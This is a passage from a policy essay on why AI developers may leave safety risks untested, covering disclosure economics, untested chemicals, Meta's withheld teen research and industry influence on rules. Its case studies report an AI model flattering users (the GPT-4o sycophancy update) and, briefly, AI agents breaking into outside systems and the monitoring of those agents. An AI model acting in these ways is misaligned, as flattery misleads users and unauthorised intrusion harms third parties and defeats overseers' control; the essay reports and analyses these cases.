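which falls to 5% only when $n$ reaches about three million. With as many unexposed animals for comparison, a laboratory would have to look after six million mice for up to two years. Nobody will do that, but a company can't use this as an excuse for skipping a basic screening, which may take only one or two laboratory tests.

What the rules require someone to prove can affect whether a study is possible. In the early 1990s, regulators in the United States and Canada judged chlorine-based chemicals one at a time. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body to the two governments, said that nobody could test tens or hundreds of thousands of substances this way. They wanted governments to presume the whole class dangerous and leave companies to show which uses were safe and essential. An industry representative replied that conclusions about a product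 had to depend on its own physical and chemical properties, so each side was asking for research that the other would have had to do.

### What a developer may lose by testing

Lawyers can obtain a company's internal documents in a lawsuit, so a written finding can hurt the company that paid for it, which is the reason for the legal warnings about engineers' emails. Casper and colleagues also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California appeal, as a case Ford lost after discussing risks in documents that the other side could obtain. The case concerned the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, and the jury heard about Ford's own crash tests.

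Ford got into trouble because it sold the car despite the test results. A company that fixes whatever it finds has less to fear from its records. But it has to decide whether to test before it knows how much a fix would cost.

A result can also oblige a developer to keep an expensive promise, such as OpenAI's to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities. A developer has to keep such a promise only once it knows that a model has crossed the threshold, so it can put off the expense by testing late or badly. Chemical makers faced similar pressure. According to Wagner, a company that reported worrying research could expect regulators to demand more tests or restrict its product, but they would probably overlook a company with nothing to report.

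Competition makes delay more damaging to a developer, because rivals can use the time to catch up. If their models have the same flaw, they may also benefit from the finding without having done the research.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a new model for a particular danger. The numbers are invented. The test costs 5. There is a 30% chance that the danger is real, in which case it will cause an accident unless the developer tests for it and fixes it. Fixing it costs 100 in delay but spares the developer 60 of its own losses from the accident. A clean result is worth 10 because it reassures customers. On average, testing is worth

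$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 60 - 5 = 7 - 30 + 18 - 5 = -10$$

to the developer, so it does better not to test. But if the accident would cost society 1,000 in all, testing prevents an average loss of 300 at an average cost of 35.

More generally, if the chance of danger is $p$, a clean result is worth $g$, the accident would cost the developer $L$, delay costs $D$ and the test costs $c$, the value of testing is

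$$V = (1-p)g + p(L-D) - c.$$

With the other numbers unchanged, $V = 5 - 50p$, so a developer gains from testing only if it thinks the chance of danger is below 10%. A developer that is almost sure its model is safe will test it, while one with serious worries won't. This happens whenever discovering a danger harms the developer more than it helps.

| Change to the example | Value of testing to the developer |
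|---|---|
| No change | −10 |
| The chance of danger is 5% | +2.5 |
| Rivals have to wait too, so delay costs only 50 | +5 |
| Customers insist on a clean result, making it worth 30 | +4 |
| The accident would cost the developer 100 | +2 |
| The test catches only one real danger in five | +2 |
| The developer can hide a bad result and release the model anyway | +2 |
| The same, but the hidden result would add 20 to its losses in court | −4 |

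A developer can gain more from a weak test than from a good one, because a weak test nearly always produces a clean result to show customers. This works only if customers can't tell how weak the test was.

A developer that can hide a bad result has a reason to test, but the public gains nothing from the finding unless an employee or inspector reveals it. A developer may prefer not to know about a risk if a court would punish it for having known. Making the developer pay more for an accident, whether or not it had tested, gives it more reason to test.

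### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

In the example, the developer would run the test if it could hide a bad result, but not if it had to reveal the danger and then fix it. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to disclose can discourage testing even if tests are free. Without the duty, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom argued, so the seller may as well test and publish. Under the duty, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller that says nothing has no results to disclose, so it can leave the product untested without raising suspicion.

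In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that each make a different product and can pay for a test to learn how harmful it is. Consumers buy less if they expect more harm, and they can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested its product.

Suppose each product is equally likely to be harmless or to do 8 units of harm. With one simple form of demand, a firm earns $(10-h)^2/4$ if consumers expect harm $h$. If firms must disclose what they know, consumers expect an untested product to do 4 units of harm, and its maker earns 9. A firm that tests earns 25 if its product is harmless and 1 if it is harmful. The average is 13, so the test is worth 4 to the firm.

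Now suppose firms may keep quiet and half of them test. The silent firms are those that haven't tested and those that found harm. Consumers expect a silent firm's product to do about 5.3 units of harm, which leaves the firm with a profit of about 5.4.

| Rule | Profit if untested | Profit if found harmless | Profit if found harmful | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must disclose | 9 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
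| Firms may keep quiet | 5.4 | 25 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

A firm whose test would cost 6 will run it only if the firm is allowed to keep the results secret. When secrecy is allowed, testing is worth more because the firm can hide bad results and because consumers distrust firms that have shown them nothing.

With this form of demand, the information is worth 8 to society, so the duty discourages useful tests that cost between 4 and 8. Without the duty, firms will also run some tests that cost more than they are worth. Shavell (1994) emphasised this waste in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. He found that people free to keep quiet have too much reason to investigate, and concluded that sellers should have to disclose. Buyers, however, might need to be free to keep silent, because otherwise they wouldn't look for some information that society could use.

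Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society, and they give no simple way to tell which. Without a duty to disclose, the extra tests help consumers only when the news is good, because firms still hide the bad news. That could help when people wrongly avoid a safe product, but it matters much less when the purpose of testing is to catch a disaster. However, firms in the model can't use a bad result to make their products safer, whereas a real firm might do so without telling anyone.

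The effect also depends on what firms know before they test. A duty to disclose can lead to the best possible outcome when buyers and sellers start out equally informed. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that this is no longer true if owners know more about what they are selling before they investigate. AI developers often know more because they have seen how earlier versions of a model behaved. In the worked example, a developer that puts the danger at 30% won't test, but one that puts it at 5% will.

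If the government could order all the right tests, a duty to disclose the results couldn't discourage testing. But regulators rarely know enough to do this. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was. If consumers expect full compensation, they don't mind how risky the product is, so the company gains nothing by hiding a result, and the duty has no effect on testing. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, and the duty can still discourage testing. Strict liability would work less well for the worst dangers of AI, because a company can't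 compensate everyone for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

### Untested chemicals

The chemical industry shows what can happen when companies have little reason to test. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated how much toxicity information existed for several groups of substances.

| Group | Number of substances | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
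| Pesticides and their ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds made a year | 12,860 | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76% |
| Other chemicals, output unknown | 21,752 | 82% |

Companies had tested the most heavily produced chemicals no more often than other chemicals. They had done more testing on drugs and pesticides, which generally needed tests and official approval before sale.

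Wagner blames the American courts for part of this. A person who sues over a chemical must use scientific studies to show that it probably caused her illness. Usually only the manufacturer can do those studies in time, because it knows what is in the product. If it does no research, she will probably lose, which gives the manufacturer what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

She also describes a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose testing was as good as the science of the day allowed. But the plaintiff can often choose a court that doesn't accept this defence, and even in a court that does, a manufacturer can lose the defence if its tests fell slightly short. The manufacturer's own research may then become evidence against it.

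The government could have filled some of the gap. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency could order a manufacturer to test a chemical, but it generally first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large numbers of people might be exposed to it. By 1989 the agency had received complete test data for only six chemicals. An agency that needs evidence of risk before it can require a test will have the most difficulty with substances nobody has studied. Boyd (2024), in *How Environmental Law Created a World Awash in Toxic Chemicals*, similarly argues that wilful ignorance has persisted because the government has to demonstrate a significant risk before it can regulate.

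Wagner shows that manufacturers had good reasons to avoid testing and did little of it, but she doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the main cause. A full study of whether a chemical causes cancer cost $2 million to $4 million by 1996, customers tended to assume that products were safe, and competitors could use the findings for free. For these reasons, a company might have decided not to test even if it never worried about lawsuits.

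Her argument also applies only to harms that take years to appear and have many possible causes. If a product injures someone at once, the victim can usually show what happened without the manufacturer's research. The precedent therefore fits the slow effects of chatbots on users' mental health better than it fits an AI agent's attack on another company's servers.

### Reasons to test anyway

A manufacturer can test whether a solvent removes grease without learning whether it causes cancer. Usefulness and danger are harder to test separately in AI. A model that finds security flaws for a customer can also find them for a criminal, so measuring the useful skill tells a developer a good deal about the dangerous one. Developers also have to know whether an agent follows instructions, because customers won't pay for one that doesn't. They are more likely to stay ignorant of harms that don't affect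 how well the product works.

Early tests can also save money. A company that finds a flaw before release can change the design and may avoid having to withdraw the product later. Wagner cites estimates that bans cost the chemical industry $165 million for one type of plastic drinks bottle and $612 million for PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The potential savings are a strong reason to test for problems that outsiders would eventually discover, but a weak reason to test for problems that outsiders would probably never find.

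Failing to investigate a risk can count as negligence. In 1973 a US appeals court ruled against asbestos manufacturers in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, holding that "a manufacturer has a duty to test and inspect his product". Courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. In the worked example, testing and any delay cost 35 on average and prevent an average loss of 300, so a developer that didn't test would be negligent. If the developer expected to pay the full cost of an accident, testing would be worth 272 to it instead of −10.

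But someone who sues a manufacturer for breaching its duty to test must still prove that the product harmed her, which may be impossible because the manufacturer didn't test. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, proposed letting courts treat the failure to test as a public nuisance, so that nobody would have to prove an injury first.

Courts are harsher on companies that destroy evidence than on those that never collect it. When a defendant loses or destroys records that the plaintiff needs, some courts presume the defendant was at fault and caused the harm unless it proves otherwise. An AI developer that deleted its logs after an accident might face that presumption, but one that had never kept logs probably wouldn't.

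## Which safety studies of AI are missing, and why?

One way to look for gaps in research is to count what companies have published. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's models, the researchers classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses of AI, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive".

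Only about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. The table shows the main subjects. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so the counts are adjusted totals.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
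| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Relative to their output, companies studied accuracy twice as often as universities did, but medicine and misinformation less than half as often. This is roughly what we would expect if developers mainly investigate faults that customers notice. But universities, which have no product to protect, neglected AI's influence on behaviour just as much. None of the papers on that subject covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

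University researchers may have avoided these subjects because only the companies have the logs. Strauss and colleagues also think concern about human extinction led researchers to study the model itself more than its everyday use. That would be at worst a mistaken priority, not an attempt to avoid bad news. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% against 12%).

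The count covers only published work and leaves out system cards, so a study that a company ran and kept secret looks the same as one it never ran. The keyword search would also miss a paper on emotional dependence that used none of the chosen words.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, 2024) summarises a search that Ahmed and three colleagues made of more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles from 2010 to 2022. Of 1,771 companies with AI patents, only 3.3% had done meaningful work on "responsible AI", which covers ethics and effects on society. AI patents cited more than 1,400 of the industry's ordinary AI papers but only three of its papers on responsible AI. However, most of these companies don't train frontier models, and frontier developers publish much of their safety work on their own websites, which the search didn't cover.

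Neither study can show why research is missing. To find out, it helps to look at particular cases and ask whether the developer could have done the research, whether outsiders wanted it, and whether anyone has evidence that the developer avoided it on purpose.

### A test for flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made its responses far too agreeable. They flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

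OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether a malicious user could do harm. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but people often like being flattered. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway and has since said this was the wrong decision.

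OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy before releasing it. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and Anthropic had already published research on the problem. Within a week of withdrawing the update, OpenAI was adding a sycophancy test to its release process. It also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made their work part of that process. Eads and Reuter found similar gaps between departments at manufacturers.

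Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement". That criticism came after the update, but outsiders could reasonably have expected the promise to cover a fault described in OpenAI's own rules.

No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI blocked a sycophancy test, although this account is the company's own. Commercial pressure may have mattered even if nobody decided to stay ignorant. OpenAI had good measures of whether people liked a model before it had any measure of sycophancy. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI relied on users' approval again when it decided to release the model.

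### Users' mental health

OpenAI published its first detailed figures on distress among ChatGPT users in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be too attached to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that would be 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people, with some overlap.

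Outsiders can't check these estimates without knowing how often OpenAI's detection system makes mistakes. Suppose a share $\pi$ of users are in distress, and the system catches a share $s$ of them but wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else. It will flag

$$s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

of all users. If $f$ were only one in 1,000, the system would flag 0.1% of users even if nobody was in distress, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. The company warns that small differences in method can change the results a good deal.

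The same document contains better evidence of what a missing test can conceal. OpenAI already had standard tests for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It now added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the tests it runs before every release. On new sets of difficult conversations, it compared the August version of GPT-5 with an updated one:

| Kind of conversation | Already in the standard tests? | August version behaved as intended | Updated version behaved as intended |
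|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | No | 27% | 92% |

The August model did worst on the problems that OpenAI hadn't routinely tested. The three sets may not be equally hard. OpenAI also chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the model would have done better in ordinary use. But the large improvement within about two months suggests that these faults were fairly easy to fix once OpenAI measured them.

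OpenAI had evidently thought of the problem by August. In May it had written that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI was still working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5, though it could have waited for them. Nobody has produced evidence that it delayed the tests to avoid the results, and it published figures that lawyers and journalists could use against it, which is some evidence that it didn't.

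The October figures don't show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less distressed. Many people are unwell for other reasons, and some may find the chatbot comforting. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who use it less or not at all. Such research is possible. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised trial that OpenAI had already run with the MIT Media Lab on chatbots' psychological effects. In May 2025 Strauss and colleagues asked developers to open their usage data so that outsiders could look for addictive patterns, among other harms. OpenAI published totals in October, but studying how individual users change over months requires records that only the company has.

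### Trials of help with dangerous biology

Governments have often asked whether AI models can help amateurs make biological weapons. Developers' tests usually measure what a model knows, but working in a laboratory also takes practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through harmless tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

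Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% of those without) and tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups said YouTube helped them most.

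The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the core tasks. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, a trial of this kind needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people in each group. The researchers had expected the models to raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group is enough. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed almost 350 people per group. A legislator could therefore cite the trial as evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into virologists, but not as evidence that they gave no dangerous help.

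The developers could have run these trials, and Hong and colleagues list Anthropic among those that had run smaller or shorter ones. Outsiders wanted such trials, and in 2024 Bommasani and sixteen colleagues made research on marginal risk one of their priorities.

This case provides some evidence against deliberate ignorance, because a company that wanted to stay ignorant would probably not have helped pay for the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, funded it along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff from six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, helped design or run it.

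Industry money also gave the companies some influence. Hong and colleagues say that they consulted the funders but that the funders had no authority over the design. But the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers had registered their main question and method of analysis before they knew the results, so changing the analysis to hide an unwelcome answer would have been hard, but publishing that answer would still have required the board's approval.

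The researchers began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and published their results in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the much more capable models released since then. Such a trial is missing mainly because it takes a long time and needs hundreds of volunteers, though the companies could easily afford one.

### Why research trails the technology

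Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, published in *Science*, that delays like this are normal. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, they describe a cycle in which technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and data. Because the scientists can't produce good evidence of cause and effect in time, governments find it hard to regulate, which gives the companies even less reason to pay for research.

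Some of the delay would remain even if every company behaved well. Products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so two people in the same study may not be using quite the same product. A careful study can also be out of date before it is finished. Matias says that even a company's own staff may not fully understand its product at any one time.

Orben and Matias also hold the companies partly responsible. Some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety research without a kind of causal evidence that they also declined to fund. Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which would let researchers start testing remedies before proving that a product caused harm. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, policymakers would require less evidence before testing a remedy. Companies would then gain less from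 secrecy, though Orben and Matias are also asking for more resources for scientists like themselves.

Slow science explains the biology case fairly well. It doesn't explain the missing sycophancy test, which OpenAI needed only days to start adding.

### Monitoring inside the company

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had a monitoring tool, earlier warnings and a huge number of logs, but no study of them. None of the usual explanations for a missing result quite fits this case, because OpenAI had collected the evidence but hadn't put it together.

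It could have done so. After the attack, OpenAI worked out what had happened since May and published a detailed account in about five weeks. Anthropic found its own three break-ins by reviewing old tests. METR, an outside group, had also given the companies good reason to look by documenting dozens of incidents across the industry.

Monitoring seems to have become faster since then, and OpenAI's staff responded to the alert of 20 September within minutes. But one quick response doesn't show how many incidents the system misses. To estimate that, someone would have to search a random sample of logs that triggered no alert and count the incidents in them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a study of its internal agents, but either could do one or let its outside evaluators do it.

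There is no evidence that OpenAI's managers deliberately left the logs unread. Such evidence would most likely be in the messages of staff who dealt with the warnings in May and June, but the outside investigation mostly didn't cover those months. For now, poor communication within the company explains the known facts at least as well as deliberate avoidance does.

### What Meta's documents show

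Meta, which also develops AI models, faces much more specific accusations about its social media and virtual-reality products. Its critics have internal documents and sworn testimony, so they can say more about the company's motives.

In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. Those who did "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to an internal document. American school districts suing Meta allege that it then stopped the work, kept the findings secret and told Congress that it couldn't measure whether its products harmed teenage girls. *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025), a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, quotes a Meta researcher who insisted that the study did show a causal effect. Another employee compared keeping quiet to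 the tobacco industry "knowing cigs were bad" and saying nothing.

Meta says it stopped Project Mercury because the method didn't work. Legal Reader quotes its spokesman, Andy Stone, who called the project a pilot meant to overcome "expectation effects". People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it, whatever its actual effect. This is a serious problem, because participants always know whether they have given up Facebook. But it is a better reason to distrust the result than to stop looking for a better method. It also doesn't explain why Meta kept the result to itself, since the company could have published it with a warning. The school districts' lawyers chose which passages to quote, and the documents weren't public at the time of the allegation.

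Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, DC, found from a different set of documents that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their research on teenagers, specifically to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She ruled that Meta couldn't use attorney-client privilege to withhold the documents, because the privilege doesn't cover legal advice used to commit a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

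Other courts have given each side some support. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the same exception didn't apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July an appeals court in Washington refused to overturn Williams' ruling at that stage. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, notes that the court found no "clear and indisputable error", which is a much weaker finding than that her ruling was correct.

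Most of these documents concern results that Meta withheld or work that it stopped. The allegations about virtual reality come closer to strategic non-collection. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, said she was explicitly told not to study the kinds of harm children were experiencing. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes a letter in which senators say Meta's legal staff wanted to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using the platform. Under US privacy law, a company that knows it has users under 13 takes on extra duties, so a survey of children could have triggered those duties for Meta even if it had found no harm.

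The timing also suggests a reaction to earlier disclosures. Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers* (2025) reports that six researchers accused Meta of having lawyers screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies after Congress began investigating the company in 2021. Sattizahn (2025) told the Senate in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that researchers were directed how to write reports to limit the risk to Meta. If these accounts are accurate, Meta learned from the events of 2021 that its own research could be used against it, and then did less research that might cause it trouble.

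Meta called the whistleblowers' examples cherry-picked and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division. Those approvals rule out a complete ban on such research, but a company could approve 180 studies and still refuse the few that mattered most. A list of the proposals Meta rejected would be more useful than the number of studies it approved.

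In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after the state accused it of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and effects on mental health, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing products that harmed a young woman, as KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. Both companies said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. The juries judged what the companies knew, said and built, so the verdicts don't settle whether Meta refused to investigate other dangers.

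Meta's conduct is a reason not to read much into the lack of incriminating documents in the AI cases, though it isn't evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic intended. The public learned about Project Mercury five years after the study, and only because a lawsuit forced Meta to hand over its files. If someone at OpenAI had rejected a sycophancy test in early 2025 because the results might be awkward, outsiders probably wouldn't know yet.

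## Who asks for proof, and does the asking delay rules?

Critics who compare demands for proof with the doubt the tobacco industry manufactured need to show that the demands come from the people who hold the evidence, or from people they pay, and that the demands delay rules.

The best-known demands for proof came from a mixed group. Governor Newsom and the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 had no test results to hide. Martin Casado invests in AI companies. Of the seventeen researchers who wanted a "high evidentiary standard", only one, a vice president at Meta, helped run a large developer's research. But critics chose these examples for what the people said, so a systematic count would be better evidence. The closest thing to one covers comments that organisations and individuals send to US federal agencies.

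### What commenters tell federal agencies

Before a federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to look for "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information. The term comes from Wagner, the legal scholar who wrote about untested chemicals.

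The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for AI terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file on a particular proposal or request for information. Each one they kept was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates, unreadable files, and comments under two pages, which left 2,664. Most of the short comments came from individuals.

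They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to pick out the sources that each comment cited. In a check against 101 comments marked by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the kind, and about four-fifths of what it returned was correct. They sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, using fixed rules, a Claude model and manual checks. They also sorted the commenters into six groups, mostly by having a Claude model look up each organisation's main activity. The model got 84 out of 100 right in a test, and the researchers kept only the answers it was most confident about.

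Long comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared groups at equal length. Their model gives the expected number of citations as roughly

$$C = 4.0 \times r \times \left(\frac{w}{w_0}\right)^{1.26},$$

where $w$ is the comment's word count, $w_0$ is a typical word count, and $r$ compares the group with businesses.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to businesses ($r$) | Expected citations at typical length | Research articles, relative to businesses |
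|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited about half as many sources as universities for the same amount of text, and they relied mainly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest this reflects a division of labour, in which companies comment informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

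The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies do in public health consultations, but found no reliable difference between the groups. 38 commenters, only ten of them businesses, made 55% of all the citations to a commenter's own work. The researchers nevertheless claim in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, which their figures contradict. Universities' own papers made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses.

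Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. This is a fair reading of the counts, but Wagner's theory is about companies that supply too much information, while critics of AI developers mostly complain that the developers supply too little. A developer can't cite an unpublished safety test without revealing that the test exists, so its comment would have few citations whether the developer had no evidence or was keeping a great deal of it private.

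The count doesn't show who asks for proof either. A commenter can demand strong evidence without citing anything, and the researchers didn't examine how commenters used their sources. They say that businesses' thin citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and that such calls may be a way to delay regulation. But they didn't count those calls or measure any delay. Their "businesses" category includes companies of every kind, so the results are only weak evidence about frontier developers.

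The study also doesn't cover lobbying or private meetings, which don't appear in a docket and where companies may have much more influence. Tran and colleagues acknowledge the industry's large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They also cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. If that holds for AI, the number of sources a comment cites doesn't reliably predict its effect.

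### Industry money in universities

Companies might also pay other people to ask for proof. The tobacco company Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no known links to the industry who could testify against rules on second-hand smoke, in what it called Project Whitecoat. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), a study of technology companies' funding of computer science, takes its name from that project.

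They checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For many professors, they couldn't find enough information to tell. The last column below shows the lowest and highest possible shares, depending on whether none or all of these professors had received money.

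| Professors | Known to have had company funding | Known not to have had it | Unknown | Share of those known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Companies funded the ethics researchers at the same rate as AI researchers in general. We would expect this if the companies were simply paying for AI research, though some grants could still have had another purpose.

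When past jobs, internships and graduate funding are also counted, 84% of professors with known histories had some tie to these companies. They make up 47% of all 267 professors in the study. Casper and colleagues reprint this result in their paper on evidence-based policy and say in the caption that "the large majority of academic CS faculty" have had such funding or jobs. The study supports that claim only for professors with known histories at four elite universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying their findings to all academics.

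The newer *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 10% of the papers at top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. This figure is much lower than the older study's, partly because the older study counts a professor who once won a company award as funded for life, while the newer one counts only the papers a company paid for.

Neither count shows how the money affected anyone's opinions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that a person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies intend to influence academics, since no lawsuit has forced these companies to release their files, as happened with tobacco companies. They think money can shift research without anyone intending it, because professors who need grants will propose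 work that funders like. They also give a few examples of companies using research politically. Eric Schmidt of Google, for instance, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding. Neither study compared what funded and unfunded academics say about AI rules, which would be necessary to connect funding to demands for proof.

### What the campaign money asks for

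AI investors and executives spent heavily on the November 2026 US congressional elections, and the groups they funded have publicly stated their goals. The first large group, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Casado's firm, each gave it $12.5 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman was another major donor.

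A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to election filings cited in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money didn't go towards elections.

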